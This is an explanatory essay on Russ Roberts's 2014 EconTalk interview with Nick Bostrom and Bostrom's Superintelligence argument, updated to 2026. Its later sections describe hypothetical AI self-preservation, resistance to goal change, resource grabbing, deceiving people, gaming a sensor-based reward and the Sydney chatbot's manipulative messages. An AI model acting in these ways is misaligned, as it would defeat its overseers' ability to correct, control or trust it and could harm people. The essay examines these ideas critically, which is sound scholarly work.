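# Russ Roberts's 2014 EconTalk interview with Nick Bostrom on superintelligence

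## What was the interview, and what had Bostrom argued?

On 1 December 2014 the podcast EconTalk released an interview in which its host, the American economist Russ Roberts, talked with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Oxford University Press had published the book that summer. In it, Bostrom argues that machines far more intelligent than people could end human existence unless people work out beforehand how to control them. The interview was number 449 in the series and runs for about 69 minutes.

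The published description of EconTalk's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) lists the likelihood of the worst scenarios, strategies that might reduce the risk, the effects on labor markets, and how people would flourish in a world of superintelligent machines. Work and wages fill only part of one chapter in Bostrom's book, but they matter more to an economics program. EconTalk's tags for the episode include "labor", "robots" and "jobs", as well as "singularity", a popular word for the moment when machine intelligence far surpasses human intelligence.

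This account takes Bostrom's positions from the book and his other writing of the time, and Roberts's doubts from other interviews, whose dates are given. It does not draw on a transcript of this conversation.

### Roberts and Bostrom in 2014

Roberts earned his doctorate in economics at the University of Chicago under Gary Becker and later taught at George Mason University. In March 2006 he started EconTalk, a weekly show on the Library of Economics and Liberty, a website sponsored by the foundation Liberty Fund. He usually talks for an hour with a single guest, often another economist. By 2014, according to Econ Journal Watch's *Russell Roberts*, he was a research fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, blogged at Café Hayek, and had made two rap videos with John Papola in which Keynes and Hayek argue about economics. His book on Adam Smith's moral philosophy came out that same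 year.

The name of the blog helps to explain his questions. Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist, argued in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" that the knowledge an economy runs on is spread among millions of people. A shipper knows which boat is half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge is never written down, and nobody could send it all to a central office. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. On this view a central planner, however clever, fails for lack of facts. Economists call this the knowledge problem, and a long interview with Roberts in the libertarian magazine Reason had a segment devoted to it.

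Someone who thinks this way will want to know what a very intelligent machine could find out, and whether intelligence would be enough for it to run a company, let alone the world. These are good questions to put to Bostrom, but they don't refute his argument. Hayek had human planners in mind. A machine might gather far more information than a ministry could, and it could also read prices and trade like everyone else in a market.

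Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an interdisciplinary research group there that studied large questions about humanity's prospects. He directed the institute from 2005 to 2024, according to his *CV*, and from 2011 to 2014 he also ran an Oxford program on the impacts of future technology. His biography on the University of Oxford philosophy site lists a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic as well as philosophy, and puts existential risk first among the subjects he is best known for. He uses that term for risks that threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He had been writing about such risks for more than a decade before the book, and superintelligence was only one of them.

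### The argument of the book

Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition does not require the machine to be conscious or to resemble a person.

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so helps it reach a final goal. For most people, money is an instrumental goal because they want it for what it buys. The *control problem* is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers want, or at least does them no harm. Doing them no harm is a much lower standard than doing what they want, but Bostrom would count meeting even that standard as an achievement.

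With those terms the book's central argument comes down to five steps.

1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence. Bostrom describes several routes, among them artificial intelligence written as software and whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as the brain would.
2. The rise from roughly human level to far beyond it may be fast, because machines that can do research could improve themselves or design better machines. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion.
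3. The first project to get there may gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to.
4. The machine's final goals need not be ours. High intelligence does not bring humane values along with it, and many quite different final goals would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and to resist being switched off.
5. People must therefore solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists, since they may get no second attempt.

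The book opens with a fable that illustrates the fifth step. A flock of sparrows, tired of building nests, decides that a tame owl would be a great help. A fretful sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame one. The answer is that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, so they should start there. Most of the flock flies off to look for an egg, while the few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl and find it difficult without one to practice on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

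Nearly every step contains a "may" or a "need not" because Bostrom himself hedges, and he warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. His case depends least on the third step. A later chapter considers a world where many machines arrive at about the same time and none dominates, and he still finds much to worry about, including what happens to human wages.

Numbering the steps of an argument is useful because a skeptic then has to say which one he rejects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose work Bostrom draws on, later used this method with another economist, Bryan Caplan, who had asked why people who worry about one catastrophe don't worry about the others. Yudkowsky replied with his own numbered list and asked which of the statements Caplan denied, starting with the claim that intelligence can serve any compact goal. Caplan (2016) published the reply on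 the same website that hosts EconTalk.

Roberts doubts the argument at three points. He questions whether superintelligence can be built and whether intelligence by itself would confer much power, which bears on steps 1 to 3. Hayek is relevant here, and step 3 looks the most vulnerable, because dominating the world takes a great deal of knowledge about it. Roberts objects to step 4 by asking why a machine would want to do harm. He also doubts step 5, because if people build a superintelligence, it is natural to suppose that they could also supervise it, confine it or turn it off, and then the problem would hardly need solving decades ahead.

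Doubt about one step weakens Bostrom's argument less than it may seem to. Suppose someone gives each of the first four steps an even chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. That person thinks Bostrom is probably wrong, but still accepts a 6 percent chance of a dominant machine whose goals need not be ours. Few people would board an aircraft with that chance of crashing. To dismiss the argument, a critic has to show that at least one step has a probability close to zero, or that the problem in the last step will resolve itself.

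The philosopher Nicholas Agar tries the latter in *Don't worry about superintelligence*. He grants that AI raises problems nobody can solve today, but argues that we can rationally expect to solve some unsolved problems, including that of an unfriendly superintelligence. He concludes that fear of a very improbable disaster should not delay the benefits of AI. His argument is weaker than it looks, since such problems usually get solved because people work on them, and Bostrom is mainly asking for people to work on this one.

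### The reception

The book reached the general public unusually quickly for a work of Oxford philosophy. In early August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. By the middle of September a post on the community site MetaFilter, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), linked to a review by Ron Bailey in Reason, an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, and an extract in Slate under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The post introduced the subject through *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, which was common but misleading. Bostrom worries about a machine that very competently pursues a goal slightly or wildly different from what people wanted, and his argument requires neither a robot army nor a machine that comes to resent its makers.

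When readers on the forum LessWrong discussed Bailey's review in *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, one suspected that Bailey had misread a survey of AI researchers by Bostrom and Vincent Müller. According to this reader, half of the researchers gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by a certain date, which is much less alarming than predicting outright that it would arrive by then. Another reader remarked on how much awareness "one high-status academic can raise by writing a book".

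In October Musk told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon and called for some regulatory oversight. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier took the other side that autumn. In *The Myth Of AI*, the online magazine Edge introduced Lanier with questions from Bostrom's book and invited other scientists to respond. A week before the EconTalk episode, Bostrom was the guest on a technology program with Leo Laporte, TWiT's *Nick Bostrom* (2014). The day after the EconTalk episode, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Later that month Stanford University announced a hundred-year study of AI's effects, and CNN's website ran an opinion piece on AI as an existential risk. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Open thread, Dec. 22* (2014) thought the CNN piece noteworthy because the subject had rarely appeared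 anywhere so mainstream.

None of this attention is evidence that Bostrom was right. Musk and Hawking were not AI researchers, and neither offered an argument that the book lacks. More considered reviews came later. Brundage (2015), writing in the journal *Futures*, judged that the book had substantially raised the standard of work on long-term AI risk, which had until then appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Goertzel (2015), who ran an AI company, examined the argument at length and took Bostrom to want AI development heavily regulated and perhaps restricted to a small set of researchers with government approval. That goes further than the book's closing chapters, where Bostrom mostly asks for more research on the control problem and for more capable people to work on it. In May 2015, staff at the funder Open Philanthropy consulted Bostrom as part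 of an investigation into global catastrophic risks (*A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, 2015).

Roberts returned to the subject on 15 December 2014, two weeks after the Bostrom episode, when he interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Roberts told Marcus that many people in AI think strong AI is only a matter of time and expect enormous consequences, possibly even a threat to the human race. In EconTalk's *Gary Marcus on the Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2014), Marcus shared some of the concern about human flourishing and wanted higher programming standards, so that mistakes would be less likely to end in catastrophe. But he thought truly transformative machines were still a long way off, because hardware had improved exponentially so far but software had not.

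## Can machines become far more intelligent than people, and what would be left for people to do?

In January 2011, almost four years before he came across Bostrom's book, Roberts talked for more than ninety minutes with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about whether robots could bring on a singularity. Roberts said that the idea might sound crazy but that Hanson made it "actually sound plausible". According to Hanson's account in Overcoming Bias' *Roberts On Robots*, Roberts still had two doubts, one about the brain and one about wages.

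Hanson argues that the brain is a mass of cells that send signals to each other and are made of the same familiar parts as everything else. Scientists know well how such parts interact at close range, even if they usually can't calculate the large-scale results. So, he argues, a good enough model of the parts and their connections must turn the same inputs into the same outputs as the brain does. Roberts called this reductionist and said that, as a religious person, he could imagine something in the brain that nobody can observe.

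Hanson claims only that the model would behave as the brain does, and he can leave open whether it would have a soul. Roberts's objection defeats that claim only if the unobservable part does something no mechanism could do, such as solving a problem or choosing a word. The weaker point in Hanson's argument is the phrase "good enough". The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but by 2014 nobody had a simulation that reproduced its full behavior.

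By December 2014, Roberts's doubt was mostly about progress. In a conversation with Gary Marcus that month, excerpted on the blog Afflictor, he granted that Google Translate, Siri and the navigation app Waze were real advances, but called such programs "idiot savants". He asked whether the rest was just a matter of time. Marcus thought it probably was, and that the open question was whether it would take "decades or centuries". He rejected the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that true artificial intelligence would arrive in about fifteen years.

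Roberts also asked Marcus why everyone was suddenly so worried when there had been so little progress. Roberts said people were not close to understanding the brain or to building a machine that could think, learn or improve itself. Marcus shared some of the worry and could not fully explain its timing, but he said researchers in the field expected nothing too exciting in the next ten years.

Roberts's view of machine learning was already out of date. A year earlier, the London company DeepMind had described a program that learned to play seven Atari games using only the screen and the score. He and Bostrom were closer on the larger question than they sound. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, states the book's premise as superintelligence being likely within "decades to centuries", which is also Marcus's range. Someone who thinks superintelligence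 is a century away can accept that premise and dispute only how urgent it is.

### Five routes

Bostrom's case did not depend on copying the brain, which is only one of the paths to superintelligence in his book. The LessWrong reading guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations.

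Bostrom's main reason for optimism about building artificial intelligence is that evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead might do it with less waste. But he sees a flaw in this argument. Any creature that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, however rare such planets are, so we can infer little from our existence about how hard it was. He also estimates that replaying evolution on computers would take more computing power than another century of progress in chips would supply, so engineers would need shortcuts.

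In whole brain emulation, technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, reconstruct its network from the images, and run the result on a powerful computer. Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, September 2014) that this needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. A perfect copy would keep the person's beliefs and personality. He expected a cruder technique to come first and produce a distorted, only roughly human mind. Even before that, he thought, the research would probably contribute to AI that borrows from the brain's design.

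In the same article, Bostrom called an indirect path through biology perhaps the most attractive. People would first improve human thinking, for instance through genetic engineering and better institutions, and these more competent people would then build the machines. According to the book, picking the best of ten embryos by genes linked to intelligence might add up to about 11.5 IQ points. The child would still need twenty years or more to grow up and join a laboratory, which makes this the slowest of the five.

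Bostrom expects little from wiring brains to computers. The surgery is risky, and a faster connection would not help much, since the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second and the hard part is making sense of them. Networks and organizations are the route closest to Roberts's own thinking. A reader of Hayek might say that the market is a superintelligence of this kind and has existed for centuries. Bostrom would answer that markets and firms still fall far short of what he has in mind, because a group can divide up many problems but can't always match one mind that grasps the whole.

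Having several paths to superintelligence makes it more likely that one will work, but their chances of success aren't independent, because most need better computers and two need better brain science. Roberts's religious doubt applies only to brain emulation. A machine not modeled on the brain could still surpass people, much as aircraft surpassed birds.

Nothing obvious would stop machines at the human level of intelligence. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2014 ran at around two billion cycles a second. A brain has to fit inside a skull, but computers can fill a warehouse. The owner of a trained program can also copy it in minutes, whereas every human expert has to learn from scratch.

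### How fast would it go?

Bostrom describes the pace of improvement with a formula:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance**

*Optimization power* is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve. When it is high, a lot of work produces only a small gain. At first the effort comes from human programmers. Once the system can do AI research, it contributes too, and each gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

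If optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a fixed percentage rate, as money does at compound interest. The equation is d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *I* is intelligence and *k* is the growth rate, so after *t* years intelligence has multiplied by e to the power *kt*. If *k* is 0.69 a year, intelligence doubles every year and reaches about 1,000 times its starting level after ten years.

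Nearly everything in that result depends on constant recalcitrance, which is what a skeptic should deny. Easy improvements tend to come first. Here is the same case with the same starting rate, under different assumptions about how the difficulty grows:

| How recalcitrance behaves | Intelligence after ten years |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | about 1,000 times the start |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | about 8 times |
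| Rises with the square of intelligence | about 4 times |

The economist Bryan Caplan makes this objection in Bet On It's *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, which is about a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He argues that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the one before. He adds that clever adults don't get cleverer with time, and that even those who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to, which makes him doubt that anyone can.

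The comparison with people is poor because programmers routinely change software, run the new version overnight and keep it if it does better, which no psychologist can do with her own brain. Caplan's argument from diminishing returns is stronger, but it doesn't establish where the gains level off. Bostrom is wrong if they level off just above the best human minds, but if they level off at eight times that level (though it's unclear what "eight times" means for intelligence), the machine would only arrive later and the problem would remain. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, so it would be odd if the ceiling for all possible minds were near the human level.

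Bostrom himself concedes a good deal here. One of his worked examples reaches infinite intelligence after eighteen months. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, a defender of the book notes that Bostrom offers such equations "for illustration only" and says that recalcitrance would stop being constant near the physical limits of information processing, "if not sooner". Intelligence may not even be a single quantity. The formula helps show where people disagree, but it can't settle who is right.

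Bostrom distinguishes three speeds at which machines might rise from human level to superintelligence, and he thinks the slow one is the least likely. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* defines slow as decades or centuries, moderate as months or years, and fast as minutes to days. One participant in the discussion of the guide found Bostrom's case for speed weak. Part of that case rests on what Bostrom calls overhangs, which are resources that already exist when the right program arrives, such as spare computers or a huge library of text for it to read. The participant thought that AI had probably used these up already, and that each could give only one boost in any case.

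The first half of that reply has not held up. In 2014 no program had learned much from the text of the internet. Over the next decade companies trained language models on a large part of it, and the models' abilities improved sharply. The second half still holds, because the gain from learning a body of text for the first time comes only once.

### When did experts expect it?

Bostrom's book reports surveys he and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups of researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 of about 550 replied. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Respondents also gave a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Two of the four groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general machine intelligence,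 and people who go to those are more likely than most to take the idea seriously.

Bostrom thought his respondents gave too little weight to late dates, and that a 10 percent chance of no such machine by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. Roberts could have quoted him in support of his own view.

A decade later, in the fall of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same question had produced a date of 2060 a year earlier. But when Grace's team asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for full automation was 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between the answers suggests that readers should not rely heavily on either.

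### The doubts of 2014, seen from 2026

The ten years covered by Marcus's prediction ended in December 2024. By then hundreds of millions of people had used ChatGPT, so he was wrong to predict "nothing too exciting". Kurzweil's fifteen-year prediction runs until 2029.

Mathematics gives the clearest measure of what has happened since. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. When Epoch launched the top level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether every well-behaved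 linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that does not. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras adds in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

Roberts's claim to Marcus that nobody is close to a machine that can think no longer holds, at least if thinking includes finding a proof that human mathematicians had failed to find for decades. The same kind of model also writes software and discusses Homer, so it is not an idiot savant in the way Siri was. These abilities still fall short of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

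In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. A proof is about the easiest thing to check, and how well someone runs a hospital or a foreign policy is much harder. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but argue that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects.

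Roberts now says something similar. When he interviewed the economist Tyler Cowen for EconTalk (2026) in February, he described how a chatbot will explain a subject over and over, and called it "an amazing thing". He also said he would choose a driverless car over a human driver. But he doubted that AI would be good at designing laws, because governing involves trade-offs and has no single right answer. Roberts no longer disputes that AI is clever, but he applies Hayek's suspicion of planners to it. Cowen replied that he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current leaders, and that the real problem was whether people would listen.

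Slow organizations can hold back AI only while AI has to work through them. A hospital that takes five years to change its routines delays the benefits of better diagnosis but does little to slow a program that writes the next program. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. If AI research were automated, the outcome under Bostrom's formula would depend on how fast recalcitrance rises, which mathematics benchmarks can't measure.

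### Wages, and then purpose

In 2011 Roberts also doubted, on economic grounds, Hanson's argument that cheap robots would pull down wages for whatever work they did. Hanson compared the robots to trillions of immigrants waiting offshore, all willing to work for a dollar an hour. If a country let in as many as wanted to come, he argued, wages there would fall to a dollar an hour. Roberts, who doesn't think that immigration lowers wages, objected that some workers would earn more because their labor complements what the robots do. A reader of Overcoming Bias added that wages did not seem to drop when machines replaced muscle around 1900 or when computers took over clerical work in the 1980s.

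Both economists can be right, at different stages. If a machine translates contracts for ten cents a page, a human translator can no longer charge more for the same work, but a lawyer who handles foreign contracts gets more done and may earn more. Roberts's argument holds as long as complementary jobs like the lawyer's remain. Once machines can also do the legal work, and everything else the lawyer might turn to, for a few cents, no such jobs remain except where customers specifically want a human. The dispute about wages therefore depends on whether it is feasible to build the machines Bostrom is writing about, which could do practically all jobs. The history of 1900 and the 1980s is evidence about machines that could do only some.

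Bostrom's own example in the book is the horse. Carriages and plows made horses more useful, but then cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people can own things. Bostrom notes that owners of capital receive around 30 percent of the world's income and workers the rest. If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners. Total output would also soar, so even someone with modest savings could become rich, but someone with no savings would depend on the state or on charity.

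In February 2026 Roberts asked Cowen about the popular version of this fear, that most people would end up unemployed and poor, with comforting someone "with a warm look" as the only occupation left. He also asked whether spending might collapse if half the population had no wages. Cowen expected plenty of new jobs in energy, in testing the drugs that AI will propose, and in government law, since AI would require many new statutes. He thought machines might write the statutes better but people wouldn't let them. He was confident there would be no mass unemployment, because producing goods generates the income to buy them.

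That last argument addresses the worry about spending, but it doesn't show that people would receive the income as wages. In Bostrom's scenario, it goes to whoever owns the machines. Cowen's new jobs also depend on there being work that machines can't yet do or that people won't hand over. His forecast may well be right for the next ten years, but it is of little use for predicting a world with superintelligence.

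Roberts was less worried about income than about what people would do all day. John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren's generation would be far richer and work far less, and Roberts thought Keynes was right about the wealth. When Cowen said that people would be better off, Roberts objected that this seemed to mean only more goods and services. "Work as a source of meaning is not unimportant in the modern world," he said. He wanted to know whether people would still have careers in which they could improve themselves. Cowen was not very worried about leisure, though he agreed that it is bad for some people.

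In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that the transition to superintelligence goes well and makes human labor obsolete, and asks what would then give life meaning. Roberts calls the book "wondrous" on Bostrom's website for it. They discussed it in a second EconTalk interview, *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work (with Nicholas Bostrom)*. According to the interview's published description, Bostrom is optimistic about people's ability to thrive without work, and art and religion might become more necessary.

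Beyond the loss of paid work, Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which people no longer need to do anything as a means to something else, because machines do it better. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* gives child care as an example. A parent could still look after a child, but would know that the child might be better off with the machine. Bostrom thinks most people would still enjoy things that are good in themselves, such as tasty food. That is plausible as far as pleasure goes, but Roberts had asked Cowen about the chance to get better at something that matters, which enjoying food doesn't provide.

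## Why would a machine pursue goals that harm people?

*Superintelligence* is mostly about how things could go badly, and Roberts was slow to believe in that danger. In a March 2023 EconTalk interview with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, he recalled Bostrom arguing in 2014 that AI could get smart enough, and understand us well enough, to trick us into doing its bidding. "So I've been a skeptic," Roberts added. Later he put the skeptic's case to Hoel, saying that a program may pass exams, but it isn't sentient, and "it's not going to have desires".

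A machine's ability to trick people doesn't explain why its goals would harm them. Bostrom's explanation doesn't require the machine to have desires in the sense Roberts had in mind. He uses "goals" to mean the outcomes a machine reliably steers toward. A chess program, for example, feels nothing about winning but reliably picks moves that lead to a win, and doubting that it "really" wants to win doesn't help its opponent. Bostrom then defends two claims, one about which goals a clever machine could have and one about what it would do to reach them.

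### Any goal with any intelligence

The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be highly skilled in these ways and have only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might understand that people find this pointless, but that knowledge would give it no reason to stop.

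The words "more or less" are there to allow for unusual exceptions. A very simple mind can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose main goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

Moral philosophy offers a more serious challenge. Yudkowsky included the claim that "moral internalism is false" in the list of statements that Caplan published. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has, for that reason alone, some motive not to do it. If they are right, and if a good enough mind could discover moral truths, a superintelligence might learn to behave decently through reasoning. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

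Bostrom does not need to settle whether internalism is true. Even if judging an act to be right always brings some motive to do it, a machine could have a much stronger motive to do something else. A machine could also predict exactly which acts people will call wrong without making any moral judgment of its own, much as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without sharing it.

The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. It refutes the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine is bound to be good. Bostrom argues separately that a programmer in a hurry would probably install a simple goal, because it is much easier to write in code than human happiness. This claim about how people build machines has aged worse than the thesis.

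### Five things almost any agent would seek

Bostrom's second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals, including harmless-sounding ones like counting sand, would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described similar drives in a 2008 conference paper, which Brundage cites as an example of work that preceded the book. Bostrom lists five of these shared means.

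The first is self-preservation. A machine can't count sand after someone has dismantled it, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it doesn't fear death. That reason disappears if a replacement would do the job equally well.

Bostrom also expects a machine to keep its final goals unchanged, because it will judge any proposed change by its current goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he can see that taking it would lead to deaths. But an agent might change its goals in some cases, for example to win the trust of partners who can inspect them.

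Cognitive enhancement helps with nearly any task, though only until the effort of further thinking outweighs the benefit. Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. Resources, the last of the five, are useful for almost everything. People usually stop accumulating them because they care about other things, such as seeing their children, but a machine with one open-ended goal has no other goal to make it stop.

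None of these aims is sinister in itself. An ordinary company also tries to survive, keep to its mission, hire clever people, improve its equipment and raise capital. The aims become dangerous when people need the same resources, or want to change the machine's goals, and the machine is strong enough to overpower them. A weak machine with the same aims might do better to trade with people, or to obey them for now, which is a problem for anyone trying to control it.

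### The paperclip factory

Bostrom's best-known example puts the two theses together. The owner of a factory asks a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible.

1. The machine takes this as its final goal. Orthogonality enters here, because high intelligence does not lead it to swap the goal for a more sensible one. It may well realize that the owner only wanted enough clips to sell. But its goal is paperclips, and pleasing the owner is something else.
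2. It collects clips, then sees that it could get more if it were smarter, and so tries to improve its own algorithm. The example runs this way in CSER's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article on the website of a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk. Instrumental convergence enters at this point, starting with cognitive enhancement.
3. It designs better machinery and looks for more metal and power.
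4. It considers the people around it. They might switch it off or give it a different goal, and either would mean fewer clips. Bostrom told Vice that the machine might want to get rid of humans for this reason.
5. It notes that human bodies are made of atoms, which it could also turn into clips.

Yudkowsky put the last step in economic terms when he wrote to Caplan that the machine doesn't hate you, but "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost".

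Steps 4 and 5 also assume that the machine would win, which isn't part of either thesis. If the machine would probably lose, attacking humanity would be a bad way to make paperclips. This is one reason the speed of an intelligence explosion matters so much to Bostrom.

Bostrom finds that asking for only a million paperclips doesn't obviously help. Suppose the machine is 99.9 percent sure that it has made a million good clips, and another round of inspection would raise this to 99.99 percent. A person would stop there, since the gain is only 0.09 percentage points. But if the machine values only the probability of having met the order, and gives no weight to the other things its inspections use up, it would use any amount of steel and electricity for that gain, and it could always run another inspection. A rule that 99 percent is good enough would allow the machine to stop but wouldn't require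 it to.

In the Vice interview, Bostrom went further and said that most goals you can imagine giving such a machine would be inconsistent with human survival and flourishing. That follows only if the machine pursues its goal without limit and has nearly unlimited power to do so. Both conditions are built into the story, so it illustrates a possible failure well but is poor evidence that the failure is likely.

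### Being smart and wanting something

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known objection in his response to Lanier on Edge in November 2014, about two weeks before Roberts's interview appeared. Pinker thought that stories of AI taking over the world project the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, he said, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He argued that human tyrants want power because natural selection shaped them among competing primates, whereas an engineered machine has no such evolutionary history. He found it telling that so few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing in a typically female way, able to solve problems but without a strong desire to dominate anyone.

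Pinker's premise is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since both hold that intelligence doesn't determine goals. Pinker concludes that we have no reason to expect a machine's goals to be bad, while Bostrom concludes that we have no reason to expect them to be good. The premise alone doesn't favor either conclusion.

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, replied to the Edge discussion that same month in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). It worried that wiping people out would be an effective step toward almost any goal an AI might have, though it did not expect AIs to want this for its own sake. This is a good answer to Pinker, because an AI could seek to dominate as a means to some other goal, without any testosterone. But the argument applies only to a machine that plans far ahead toward some open-ended result. A program that translates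 a page and then stops would gain little from acquiring the world's steel. Pinker could fairly say that people should build only programs of that sort. The difficulty is that customers will pay more for a machine that takes over a whole job than for one that waits for instructions after every step.

### From possible goals to likely ones

Ben Garfinkel, who worked at Bostrom's institute, made probably the most damaging criticism in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that even if most possible goals would be disastrous in a superintelligence, we can infer little from this about the goals engineers will produce, because engineers don't pick goals at random. Similarly, most possible ways of assembling an airliner's parts yield something that can't fly, but passengers don't worry about this because nobody assembles airliners at random. Caplan had made the point more briefly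 to Yudkowsky, arguing that even if AIs aren't automatically nice, it doesn't follow that they are likely to be dangerous.

Garfinkel also doubted that engineers would first create a brilliant mind and then have to choose a goal for it. In machine learning, the same training shapes what a system can do and what it tries to do. He gave the example of a household robot rewarded only for removing dust, which may rip open the cushions to get at the dust inside. Its makers would see that it can't clean a house properly, and they would have to fix the goal to get a product that worked.

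Current training methods weaken Bostrom's example of the hurried programmer. Companies now first train a model on an enormous amount of human writing, then adjust it with examples and scores. Before anyone gives it a job, the model has learned in detail what people mean and value, including that the factory owner doesn't want to be made into paperclips.

But the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine can know what people value without pursuing it. Trainers can correct only what they notice. They will notice what the robot does to the cushions, but if it learns to sweep dust under a cabinet where the sensor doesn't reach, it gets a full score, and its makers have a robot that is good at passing the sensor's test. Garfinkel has shown that a machine's goals won't be random, but whether they will be the right ones depends on what the trainers fail to notice.

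### Roberts comes back to it

In EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (3 April 2023), Roberts said Hoel was the first person to alarm him about AI. Part of what had frightened Roberts was a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney, declared its love for a New York Times reporter and urged him to leave his wife. Another part was a scene in one of Hoel's essays, in which some of the other human species, all now extinct, invite *Homo sapiens* to join them at the campfire because the newcomer has better tools. Roberts said the scene made his hair stand on end and opened him to the possibility that the more analytical arguments had some merit.

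Roberts knew that a campfire scene isn't evidence about software. He asked whether he was reading human motives into the transcript, when Sydney "actually isn't in any sense hoping" that the reporter would leave his wife. Hoel largely agreed. He said Sydney had no goals beyond what its prompts gave it and was too scatterbrained to carry out a plan. But he thought consciousness was irrelevant, because a system that can act intelligently is intelligent whether or not it feels anything. A Western town on a film set, by contrast, is fake because you can't spend the night in its hotel.

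Hoel thought the paperclip story was too specific, because listeners quibble over the details. His own example, which he traced to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a very smart machine told to move a box across a room. The machine considers how it might fail. It could lose power, so it has a reason to keep itself running. Its user could also give it another task, so it has a reason to get as far from the user as it can.

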